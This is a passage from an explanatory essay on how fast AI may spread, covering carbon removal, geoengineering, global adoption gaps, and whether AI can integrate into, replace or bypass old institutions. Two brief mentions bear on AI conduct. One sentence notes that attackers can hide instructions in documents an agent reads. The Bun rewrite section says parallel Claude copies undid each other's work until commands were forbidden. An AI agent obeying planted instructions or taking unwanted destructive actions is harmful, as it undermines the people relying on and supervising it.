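The world will probably pass 1.5 °C of warming around 2030, and Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 23 October 2026* (2026) describes a temporary breach as now "inevitable". Whether its effects are reversible depends on the natural system affected. A large ice sheet responds so slowly that it might survive a few decades of overshoot if temperatures then fell far enough, but coral reefs could die within that time.

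Bringing warming back to 1.5 °C by the end of the century would also be hard. According to dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), the United Nations calculates that to do so, greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall 45 percent below their 2025 level by 2035. Countries' current plans would cut them by at most 15 percent.

### Taking carbon dioxide out of the air

Reversing each 0.1 °C of warming would take about 220 billion tons of net CO2 removal, according to the formula. Forster and colleagues caution that after a small overshoot, removing a ton of CO2 may cool the planet about as much as emitting a ton warms it, but that in some models removal is less effective after a large overshoot.

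Nearly all carbon dioxide removal today comes from new and restored forests, which take up roughly 1.9 billion tons a year, about half of what permanent deforestation emits. Newer methods, such as filtering it from the air with machines or turning plant waste into charcoal and burying it, remove at most about 2.2 million tons a year, less than the world's fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes. Scaling these methods to 10 billion tons a year would take about 12 doublings. If capacity doubled every three years, roughly as fast as solar power has grown lately, that would take 36 years. Removing 220 billion tons would then take another 22 years at 10 billion tons a year.

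Available land limits how much carbon dioxide plant-based methods can remove. One such method is to grow crops, burn them for energy and store the carbon dioxide underground. Pete Smith and colleagues estimated in 2016 that removing about 12 billion tons a year this way would take 380 to 700 million hectares, roughly one to two times the area of India.

Machines that capture carbon dioxide from air need far less land but a lot of energy, currently about 2,000 kilowatt-hours of heat and electricity per ton. At that rate, removing 10 billion tons a year would take energy equal to about 70 percent of the world's electricity use in 2024. AI might reduce this a lot, for instance by finding materials that release captured carbon dioxide at lower temperatures. But because the gas is so dilute, the physical minimum for separating a ton of it from air is about 120 kilowatt-hours, and working machines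 will always need more.

The best case for optimism is that transformative AI could also make energy abundant. If automated factories built enough solar panels to power the removal of 40 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, it would take another 15 years to remove the 600 billion tons added by a 15-year delay. Even with today's machines, this is physically possible, though it would need about three times the world's present electricity supply. Somebody would have to pay for the removal, since captured carbon dioxide has few buyers, and the seas would have kept rising in the meantime.

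### Reflecting sunlight

People could cool the planet much faster by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. The best-studied method is to have aircraft release sulfur dioxide in the stratosphere, where the resulting particles last for a year or two instead of the days they last lower in the atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had the same effect. It put about 15 million tons of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the world was about 0.5 °C cooler the following year. Using aircraft would also be cheap. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a modest program would cost a little over $2 billion a year in its first 15 years.

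Reflecting sunlight with particles released from aircraft would mask the warming without removing its cause. Carbon dioxide would keep making the oceans more acidic, and rainfall could shift in ways that harm some regions. Because the particles fall out of the air, aircraft would have to replace them continually, possibly for centuries, until people had removed enough carbon dioxide to do without them. If a war or political crisis stopped the flights, most of the masked warming would return within a decade or two, far faster than it would have come otherwise. Reflecting sunlight could limit a temperature overshoot while carbon removal caught up, but it would be a dangerous substitute for cutting emissions.

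One large country could carry out solar geoengineering alone, whereas almost all decarbonization needs many adopters. AI could help design the aircraft and simulate regional effects on rainfall, but tests in the real atmosphere would still be slow. Global temperature varies naturally by around 0.1 °C from year to year. If a trial cooled the planet by 0.05 °C and each year's variation were independent, scientists would need about 16 years of data to distinguish the effect from chance. A larger trial would give an answer sooner, but it would be close to full deployment.

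Even small experiments have met opposition. Researchers at Harvard University planned to release a few kilograms of particles from a balloon. In 2021 they suspended the first flight, which was only an equipment test in Sweden, after objections from the Sámi Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing any particles.

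## Uneven spread between countries

Most of the adoption figures in the earlier sections describe the United States. Most of the world's coal plants are elsewhere, and so are most of the places where a new disease is likely to jump from animals to people. Carbon dioxide and viruses cross borders, so slow adoption of AI in one country can leave others exposed.

### Who uses AI

The broadest comparison comes from Microsoft, which estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in a given period. It adjusts anonymized records of activity on its own software for population, internet access and the devices people use. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) applies the method to 147 economies. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with the latest figures from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar*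 (2026). "Global North" means roughly the richer countries, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

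The gap between the North and the South is widening in percentage points, but the ratio of their adoption rates has barely changed. This is normal early in an S-shaped curve. When two groups follow the same curve a few years apart, the gap between them first widens and then closes. The South gained 3.1 points in a little over a year. At that pace, it would reach the North's present rate in four to five years, a short delay compared with those for electricity or the telephone.

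Microsoft's measure counts a single visit to any of 19 AI tools as much as daily use, according to Forsal's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* The estimates are also less certain where fewer people use Microsoft's software. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) reports greater uncertainty for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft put China at 16.4 percent in early 2026, but China's official internet agency had already counted 515 million users, more than a third of the population, in mid-2025.

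Anthropic's index reflects how much people use AI, but it covers only the company's own product, Claude. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use. In September 2025 Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6, Canada at 2.9, Indonesia at 0.36, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. On average, a working-age Singaporean therefore used Claude about 23 times as much as a working-age Nigerian.

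Anthropic found that countries with 1 percent higher income per person had 0.7 percent higher Claude use per person. If that held at all income levels, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much per person. Strauss (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Income may therefore be a poor predictor of how early India and Indonesia, which both have large coal fleets, will adopt AI.

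According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), the top 20 countries' share of per-capita use of Claude rose from 45 to 48 percent, while use within the United States became more even. Anthropic estimated in January 2026 that American states, which share a language, a legal system and an internet that nearly everyone can afford, could reach equal use per person in two to five years if the trend continued.

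Low-income countries are furthest behind. In April 2025, about 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 percent in upper-middle-income, 4.7 percent in lower-middle-income and 0.7 percent in low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Since only about a third of people in low-income countries are online, roughly two in a thousand people there used ChatGPT.

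Business surveys suggest a smaller gap. About 23 percent of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. But formal firms are the better-equipped part of India's economy, and the difference is larger for advanced uses. Firms in developing countries mostly use AI to find information, write and translate. Comin and Mestieri found a similar pattern for older technologies, which reached poor countries after shorter and shorter delays but remained less intensively used there.

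### Why some countries lag

Internet access explains a good part of the difference. According to Microsoft, 90.1 percent of people in the North are online, compared with 65.7 percent in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and the same share of its internet users used AI as now, its AI use would rise from 15.4 to about 21 percent, closing a little under half the gap.

Cost keeps more people offline than lack of a signal does. *2bn still offline as AI era takes off* (Bika, 2026) reports that 97 percent of the world's people live within range of at least a 3G network, yet almost a quarter are offline. A basic mobile data plan costs 6.1 percent of average income in the least developed countries, compared with a global median of 1.2 percent. In low-income countries, only 57 percent of people aged 10 or older own a mobile phone. Electricity is also an obstacle, as nearly a third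 of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable supply.

Even among people who are online, limited skills and language barriers hold back AI use. Microsoft reports that 70.1 percent of people in the North have basic digital skills, compared with 48.2 percent in the South. Its *AI Diffusion Report* finds lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text for models to learn from, even after adjusting for income and internet access. AI developers can remove the language barrier themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 50 percent on a standard knowledge test in Japanese, while GPT-4o scored about 80 percent. Microsoft links Japan's recent jump in AI use partly to such improvements, but new government policies took effect in Japan over the same period, so we can't tell how much of the jump came from better performance in Japanese.

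Computing power is even more unevenly distributed than internet access. Developing economies have less than a quarter of the world's data-center capacity, and the 24 poorest have less than a tenth of 1 percent, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026). This shortage does little to stop a nurse in Zambia from using a chatbot that runs in Virginia, but it matters more to a health ministry that isn't allowed to send patient records abroad or an army that refuses to send its data abroad.

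Export controls affect mainly China. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales to most other countries as well, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May. The controls hinder training the largest models more than running ordinary ones, so they probably do little to delay software for forecasting wind power or planning a grid.

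Even a country with good connectivity has to adapt AI to local conditions. The World Bank describes a medical AI tool in Nigeria that was trained on data from rich countries and recommended far too many laboratory tests. Somebody has to notice such errors, pay to correct them and decide who is responsible. More than 80 countries had published national AI strategies by mid-2026, but only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had done so.

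### Invention and national advantage

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that these differences in adoption matter more to a country's power than who invents the best models. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the gains from general-purpose technologies come from use in many sectors over several decades, so the advantage goes to the country that adopts them most widely. Many strategists think instead that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits before others catch up.

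Ding's cases are the three industrial revolutions. Britain in the late eighteenth century had more mechanics and engineers than France who could put new machinery to work in ordinary trades, though its scientists were no better. A century later, Germany led the world in chemicals such as synthetic dyes, while the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories and became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japan excelled at consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but the United States spread computers through more of its economy. In each case Ding credits what he calls *skill infrastructure*, the institutions that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers.

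The countries that invent AI don't necessarily use it most. The United States, home of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, came 21st in Microsoft's ranking of AI use in early 2026, with a rate of 31.3 percent, compared with 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates. But small rich countries can raise their rates quickly, and occasional chatbot use is a crude proxy for the deep use in industry that Ding has in mind.

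Ding's theory rests on a few historical cases and concerns economic power over decades. It could fail for AI if the leading developers used their models to speed up research so much that others could not catch up, or if governments kept the best models at home. A powerful country is also not necessarily a safe one. Still, the institutions he emphasizes are the ones a power company or a public health laboratory needs. A country with a few brilliant AI researchers but hardly any engineers who understand both AI and the local grid would get little protection from its inventions.

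### Where the hazards are

Young coal plants are mostly in middle-income Asia. China has more than half of the world's coal-power capacity and India more than a tenth, and India's plants are on average about as young as China's. Indonesia and Vietnam opened most of theirs after 2005. These plants account for a large share of the committed emissions of the world's existing equipment. India and Indonesia score low on Anthropic's index, but it is hard to describe China as lagging, because it makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries and its companies publish some of the best freely available AI models.

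The idea that lagging countries hold more of the risk fits new diseases from animals better. In 2017 Toph Allen and colleagues mapped where such diseases are most likely to emerge, correcting for richer countries noticing and reporting more of them. The risk was highest in tropical forest regions with many mammal species, where land use was changing. In some of the least developed countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, fewer than 10 percent of working-age people use AI. Ebola probably spread in rural Guinea for about three months before laboratories identified it in March 2014, and the epidemic killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa.

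Pandemic risk can also come from richer countries. The 2009 pandemic flu virus came from pigs in Mexico, MERS passes from camels to people in Saudi Arabia, and H5N1 bird flu has infected American dairy cattle.

Nuclear weapons are concentrated in technologically advanced countries. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the start of 2025 Russia had 5,459 warheads and the United States 5,177, together 87 percent of the world's 12,241. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, France, Britain and Israel, had AI use above 30 percent in early 2026. Together they hold 47 percent of the warheads. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea together hold about 8 percent. Russia holds the other 45 percent, but Microsoft's data on AI use there are weak. The public's use of AI tools also doesn't show how quickly a government would put AI into nuclear command,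 control and communications (NC3).

Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are also concentrated in rich countries. In 2023 the Global BioLabs project counted about 70 maximum-containment laboratories that were operating, under construction or planned, roughly 60 percent of them in Europe and North America. Rich countries may run these laboratories more safely, but they do more of the work in which an accident could start an outbreak. Janet Parker, the last person known to have died of smallpox, caught it in 1978 at the university in Birmingham, England, where she worked, a year after the last natural case.

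Many outbreaks and some coal use occur in countries where AI spreads slowly, but most nuclear weapons and high-risk laboratories are in countries where it spreads faster.

### How protection adds up across countries

A country that adopts late can affect others greatly or very little, depending on the risk. In a 1983 article, the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along its shore. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so that dike determines how safe the whole island is. With missile defense, one successful shot is enough to protect everyone. Scott Barrett applied this reasoning to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

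Suppose nine of ten equally important countries adopt a useful AI tool now and the tenth waits ten years. Let q be each country's level of protection, which is 0 before it adopts the tool and 1 afterward.

| How protection adds up | World's protection | Level while one country waits |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Average of all the q's | 0.9 |
| Single best effort | Highest q | 1 |
| Weakest link | Lowest q | 0 |

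A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever people emit it, so progress on emissions depends on the sum of all countries' cuts. As an illustration, suppose AI would let any country cut its emissions by a tenth. China emits about 12 billion tons a year from fossil fuels and cement, so a ten-year delay in adopting AI there would add 12 billion tons, or about 0.005 °C of warming. The same delay in India would add about 3 billion tons, or 0.001 °C. All the low-income countries together emit only about 0.2 billion tons a year, so the delay there would add roughly 0.0001 °C. It could still harm the people living there, who might go without cheap electricity.

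Inventing a vaccine depends on the single best effort. If teams in three countries would need 100, 200 and 600 days to produce a working vaccine, the world has one after 100 days. AI that saved the fastest team 30 days would bring that date forward by 30 days, but delaying the slowest team by another year would not affect it. Extra teams are useful because any one team may fail. If each independently has a 60 percent chance of success, the chance that all three fail is about 6 percent, compared with 40 percent for one team alone.

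A vaccine developed in one country benefits others only if they can get it. By the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. After the best laboratories had developed the vaccines, vaccinating people still took work in every country.

Eradicating a disease depends on the last country to stop its transmission. Vaccination had ended smallpox transmission in most of the world long before the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977, but nobody could safely stop vaccinating until then. Wild polio now persists only in Afghanistan and Pakistan, but every other country has to keep vaccinating children because the virus can spread from there. In late 2021, a strain from Pakistan paralyzed a child in Malawi, which had not had a case for about thirty years.

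Containing a new outbreak also depends on the slowest countries. Suppose 95 of 100 countries would notice a new disease after 10 days and the other five after 60. If cases double every 10 days, an outbreak in one of the five slow countries would be 32 times as large when noticed as one in a fast country. AI that halved the detection time in the 95 fast countries would cut the average from 12.5 to 7.75 days but would not help with outbreaks that began in the other five. Cutting the detection time in those five to 10 days would lower the average only to 10 days, but it would prevent the largest outbreaks.

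A lag in poorer countries therefore matters most to the rest of the world when protection depends on the weakest link. Containing an outbreak does not depend entirely on the weakest link, because a country can protect itself somewhat with its own testing, travel measures and vaccines. The weakest link may also be a laboratory in a rich country. Slow adoption in the poorest countries hardly affects the danger of nuclear war, because only nine governments have nuclear weapons.

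### Skipping stages and importing the results

Poorer countries may not adopt new technology as slowly as richer ones did. Much of Africa never built a landline network, and people went straight to mobile phones. In 2007, the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, a service for sending money by text message, and about 70 percent of the country's households were using it within four years. Few of them had bank accounts to switch from, and sending cash by bus or with a friend was slow and risky.

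AI could reach poorer countries sooner than earlier technologies did. According to the World Bank, lower-income countries adopted steam power about 80 years after high-income ones, electricity about 40 years after and computers about 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its release. Several companies also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, so developers can adapt them to local languages without paying to train a model from scratch. Small versions can run offline on cheap devices.

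In one promising example from the World Bank, AI that reads medical images let clinics in Bangladesh screen 40 percent more patients a day for diabetic eye damage. But only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care, so there is little evidence about which tools work.

Countries can most easily skip a stage of technology they haven't yet paid for. A district without a power line can start with solar panels and batteries, much as a Kenyan village could start with mobile phones. China and India can't skip the coal plants they are already running, which matter far more for the climate than districts without power.

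A country may also benefit from AI without using it, by importing what others make with it. If AI helps Chinese factories produce cheaper solar panels, a buyer in Lahore pays less. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, more than a third of the capacity of its existing power plants, largely because households and businesses wanted to avoid expensive grid electricity. Countries can also import vaccines designed with AI, provided the producing country allows exports. In 2021 India, a major supplier to COVAX, held back doses for its own people when infections surged.

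Every country has to build at least part of its disease surveillance itself. A phone app can help a nurse recognize an unusual pattern of symptoms, but someone still has to take a sample, carry it to a working laboratory and report the result honestly. Some poor countries do this well. Rwanda, which had spent years building its health system with the help of foreign aid, held its 2024 Marburg outbreak to 66 confirmed cases and 15 deaths, largely by testing, tracing contacts and caring for patients.

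## Whether AI can fit into old institutions or go around them

Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around the electric motor. An AI system as able as a good engineer might do the redesigning itself, in which case the history of electricity would be a poor guide to how fast AI spreads. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this point by comparing advanced AI to immigrants. Skilled and enterprising immigrants find jobs or start companies soon after they arrive, without anyone first redesigning the economy for them.

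### The immigrant and the drop-in worker

Byrnes is talking about a particular kind of AI. Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do on its own what ambitious adults can do, such as founding companies, learning new skills and operating unfamiliar robots after very little practice. He grants that no such system exists yet. Surveys of how firms use today's chatbots therefore can't refute him. His argument has roughly these steps:

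1. Earlier technologies spread slowly mainly because people had to do the work of fitting them into organizations.
2. AGI could do that work itself, by reading the manuals, questioning colleagues and working out where it would be useful.
3. People who can do this become productive within weeks or months of arriving.
4. AGI would therefore spread about as fast as organizations can hire, and probably faster, because a company that has trained one copy has trained them all.

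Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized a similar idea in 2024 under the name "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a company as a new remote employee would, with an email account and a list of tasks, and uses the same software as everyone else. He also pointed out that such a worker could make adoption jump, because companies take so long to build weaker models into their procedures that many may still be doing so when a model arrives that needs no such effort.

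Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes Byrnes's passage on immigrants to support his view that adoption is slow because AI is not yet good enough. He thinks current models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist who spends part of her time deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and building a training program for every such task would cost more than it saved. A new human assistant would learn the task after a few corrections.

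Patel expects AI to need another 5 to 10 years to learn on the job as well as people do. His view therefore implies a longer wait for capable AI, followed by a shorter adoption lag. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 and adoption within a year would expect AI to be running hospitals at about the same time as someone who expects AGI in 2028 and adoption over eight years. They would disagree about what to do in the meantime, since in the first case hospitals could do little to prepare.

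A discussion under *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, an essay that expects the AI transition to take decades, describes the disagreement in economists' terms. AI can be a *complement*, which makes a worker more productive, or a *substitute*, which does the work instead. Complements spread slowly because people have to learn to use them, and they can raise demand for what they will later replace. American horse numbers grew in the early railway age because goods still had to be carried from stations. Substitutes can spread overnight. One commenter had been asking artists about decorative capital letters for a website, a job likely to take months and cost thousands of dollars, but dropped the plan the same night image generators became good enough.

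Immigrants do not enter every occupation quickly, though. An experienced surgeon who moves to the United States generally can't operate there without passing American examinations and, in most states, repeating years of hospital training. Foreign nationals generally can't hold an American security clearance. The analogy therefore works well for restaurants and software companies but badly for hospitals and missile bases, which require more than skill for entry.

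Another commenter suggests measuring integration in hours of engineering work, which AI could supply for itself. A simple formula shows how far that would go:

T = W / s + D

The time an organization needs to adopt AI consists of skilled work, which AI can speed up, and waiting that takes just as long however much skill is available, such as a legal notice period or a drug trial. If adoption takes ten years, of which six are work and four are waiting, AI that works 100 times as fast cuts the total to four years and about three weeks. How much AI can speed up adoption therefore depends on how much of the delay in each system is waiting, and whether AI could shorten that too, for instance by finding a method that needs no permit.

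AI could take over an institution's job by using the institution's existing software and procedures (*integration*), rebuilding the old system (*replacement*), or working for new organizations that do the job without reforming the old institution (*bypass*).

### Integration through ordinary screens

A drop-in AI worker has to operate software designed for people. The OSWorld benchmark tests this by having an AI carry out tasks on an ordinary computer by clicking and typing. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75 percent on a revised version in March 2026, slightly above the human baseline of 72.4 percent.

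This result supports Byrnes's view. A hospital with a twenty-year-old billing program would not have to connect the program to other software, because the AI could work through the same screens as the clerks. Incompatible old software has been one of the main reasons to expect slow adoption, and it matters much less if AI can use that software as it is.

Real jobs last longer than the tasks in the original test, however. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces those tasks with 108 complete workflows that combine several applications, specialized professional software and long sequences of steps, and that take people a median of about 1.6 hours each. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that the agents' failures involve losing track of constraints, not carrying information from one step to a later one, missing changes that the screen doesn't show, and not checking the result.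 A grid planner would make the same kind of mistake by reading in the morning that a substation is closed until June and forgetting it when filling in a schedule an hour later.

Even at the AI companies, people still decide what research needs to be done and give AI agents limited pieces of it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision. OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

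A health agency would probably have to supervise AI more closely than OpenAI's researchers do, because they know their own models better than almost anyone and their work is mostly digital. The economist Luis Garicano, interviewed in Epoch AI's *Luis Garicano not so simple macroeconomics of AI*, thinks the key question is whether AI can work on its own. As long as AI makes enough mistakes to need supervision, the supervisor's time limits how much it can do. If it stops needing supervision, he thinks a spurt of much faster growth is possible.

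### Replacement and the rewriting of Bun

Organizations keep old software partly because rewriting it costs so much. The best evidence that AI can change this comes from Bun, a program for running JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which automatically prevents many memory errors. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 and says he thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

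Sumner began by spending about three hours with Claude working out how each pattern in the old language should look in the new one. He then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Two other copies reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. Minutes into the main run, the copies started undoing each other's work, and he had to forbid the commands responsible. He monitored the process for most of the 11 days.

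The effort depended on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks on its behavior. They are written in a third language, so they worked equally well on the old program and the new one, and Claude could keep correcting its code until every test passed. Few organizations have comparable tests. Much of what a hospital's scheduling system is supposed to do exists only in the habits of its users, and somebody would have to find that out before AI could safely rebuild the system.

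Even with these tests, the new version introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed. One occurred because a line of code that ran in every version of the old program was missing from the new version meant for users, though developers' test versions worked. Sumner merged the new code on May 14 but did not yet feel confident enough to release it, and nearly eight weeks later it was publicly available only as a preview. The work that followed included 11 rounds of security review.

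Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and the year of engineering is his own estimate. But Willison, a programmer with no stake in the project, found in July that Claude Code itself was running the Rust version, apparently on millions of devices. The rewrite happened only because AI made it much less work. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on it and would have kept fixing the old errors one by one. Utilities and health departments also put up with bad software because replacing it would take too much work, so AI could remove some delays that they now regard as permanent.

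### Bypass by new organizations

New companies have no old software to replace and no staff whose habits must change. ICT Business' *AI-Native Startups Are Reaching Billion $ Valuations in Half the Time* reports on a study of start-ups that build their whole business around AI. Their revenue grew by an average of 156 percent a year, compared with 65 percent for start-ups overall. Many of them work in heavily regulated fields, including finance, health care and drug discovery, which is some evidence against the idea that regulation keeps AI firms out.

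The payments company Stripe sees the same acceleration among its customers. Of the companies founded through Stripe in 2025, 20 percent had a paying customer within 30 days, more than twice the share in 2020. SaaStr's *Stripe's Latest Data* reports that the number of companies that reached $10 million in annualized sales within three months of launch doubled in 2025. These firms also hire fewer people, but Walker's *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* notes that they spend as much as ever because spending on AI replaces some of the payroll.

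Fast early sales don't prove that a company will last. Bort (2026) reports in *More startups are hitting $10M ARR in 3 months than ever before* that investors care more about whether customers stay. The figures cover firms that chose Stripe or attracted a researcher's attention, so they leave out many failures.

The growth rates are also weak evidence of when a newcomer could match an established sector. A company with $10 million in sales that grew by 156 percent every year would need about eleven and a half years to reach $500 billion, roughly what Americans spend on electricity annually. Almost no company sustains such growth for that long. A thousand such companies together could reach that total much sooner, but each would need equipment and licenses. Many AI firms in health care sell software to hospitals and insurers and do not treat patients. They depend on these old institutions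 to adopt their products, so their growth is mostly evidence that the institutions are integrating AI quickly.

### What skill alone cannot provide

Narayanan and Kapoor expect human limits to slow AI even if its abilities keep improving. In nuclear, health and energy systems, several of these limits come from law or physics.

Liability is one obstacle to fitting AI into existing institutions. A doctor who makes a serious mistake can lose their license, and the hospital can be sued, but a model has no license or money to lose. Until the law settles who pays for a model's mistakes, hospitals may insist that a doctor sign every decision, so the work would go only as fast as doctors could sign off. Developers can remove this obstacle by accepting responsibility, as Mercedes-Benz did for the system that drives some of its cars in slow traffic. An AI company confident in its product could do the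 same in medicine if insurers would cover it.

An AI worker also needs permission to use an organization's systems. North American grid rules require utilities to check the identity and seven years of criminal history of people who get access to important control systems. Those rules were designed for people, so a regulator would have to decide how to do an equivalent check on a model. Attackers can also hide instructions in a document that an AI agent will read, so a utility has good reason to limit the agent's access.

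Secrecy is a further obstacle, because armed forces keep classified networks separate from the internet. A model has to run on approved computers inside those networks, and each update needs the same approval. Clinical trials have to wait for the body to respond and the disease to progress. Physical work needs crews and machines on site.

Legal monopolies keep newcomers from going around old institutions. In most American states, one utility holds the exclusive right to deliver electricity in its area, and several states give the existing utility the first right to build new transmission lines. Newcomers also cannot take over nuclear launches, because launching a missile without authority would be a crime.

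Byrnes and Patel could reply that governments made all these laws and can change them, and that they will if the gains are large enough. That is true of most of the laws, but a legislature has to act first, and it may have good reasons to prefer the old rule. The argument then depends on a forecast about politics, and the analogy with immigrants does little to support a forecast of fast change. Many countries restrict skilled immigration even though economists mostly think it makes them richer.

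### A launch control system, a drug and a power line

The three routes look very different in practice. The table gives an example of each.

| System | Integration | Replacement | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launch control | AI plans maintenance of the existing equipment | AI helps write and test the software for a new system | Unlawful for anyone but the state |
| Drug approval | AI drafts applications and helps officials review them | Regulators accept predictions in place of some trials | Clinics in permissive places sell drugs sooner |
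| Transmission | AI speeds up studies and raises limits on existing lines | Crews hang better wires on existing towers | Customers generate their own power |

AI could greatly shorten the time it takes to write software for a launch control system. GAO found that the Sentinel missile's software was behind schedule, and agents that can translate half a million lines of code in 11 days might help. They could also search the code for weaknesses before an adversary does. But nuclear certification exists to catch faults like the Bun error, which appeared only in the finished version, and launch crews would not have an eight-week public preview in which to find them. New silos, cables and launch centers would still have to be built, and only the president and Congress can decide how much authority a machine should have.

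Suppose a drug takes four years of laboratory work, six of clinical trials, and one of regulatory review. AI that did the laboratory work and the review ten times as fast would cut the total from 11 years to six and a half. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration began offering reviews of one to two months for selected drugs, which showed that it could shorten review by its own decision. Faster review would still leave the six years of trials.

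AI could increase the number of new drugs more than it speeds up the development of each one. Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market. If AI chose candidates well enough that half succeeded, the same trial sites and volunteers would produce about five times as many new drugs, even if every trial took as long as before. Shortening the trials would require regulators to accept other kinds of evidence. Congress took a small step in this direction in 2022 by removing a requirement to test drugs on animals and allowing computer models among the alternatives.

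Some medical treatments can bypass the usual approval process on a small scale. In 2025 Montana passed a law allowing licensed clinics to sell treatments that have completed only the first phase of trials. This may help some patients, but a pandemic vaccine has to reach most of a population, and people who distrust an approved vaccine are unlikely to take one that skipped later trials.

Suppose a transmission line takes three years for studies and design, four for permits and negotiation, and three for construction. If AI made the studies and design ten times as fast, the total would fall from ten years to 7.3. A law limiting permits and negotiation to one year would cut it further, to 4.3, and would account for slightly more than half of the combined saving. Crews can sometimes put higher-capacity wires on existing towers instead, which needs no new route and usually takes a few years at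 most.

Going around old institutions is most promising in energy. In the discussion under his essay, Byrnes responds to a worry about electricity shortages by saying that the world has plenty of open land for solar panels and that permits are easy to get for a site with no grid connection. A data center in a desert can run this way, but an apartment block in Chicago or a steelworks that needs steady power through the winter can't. A new factory that runs on its own solar panels avoids adding to emissions, but it doesn't close any existing coal plants.

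### Crises as accelerators

Governments can shorten D, the waiting time in the formula, when they are frightened enough. They authorized the COVID-19 vaccines on emergency terms after paying companies to run development stages in parallel. In 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies to Germany, the German parliament shortened permit procedures for gas terminals and waived some environmental assessments. The first floating terminal opened that December after about 200 days of construction. This was much easier than building a power line across three states, because the terminal was an existing ship moored to a new pier.

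*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, collects figures on how crises affect manufacturing. The table gives each year's output as a multiple of the previous year's.

| Product | Before the crisis | During the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
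| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Even so, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Ukraine's small attack drones are the best example of going around existing institutions under pressure. Production started in small workshops outside the traditional arms industry and grew to more than 2 million drones a year.

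Acting quickly in a crisis can reduce safety. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles onto alert in Montana. The design required crews in two launch centers to agree before a launch, but only one center was ready. According to the political scientist Scott Sagan, officers got around this within days by rigging the equipment so that they could launch without the second center. A government that hurried AI into nuclear warning systems during a confrontation could also give up safeguards for speed.

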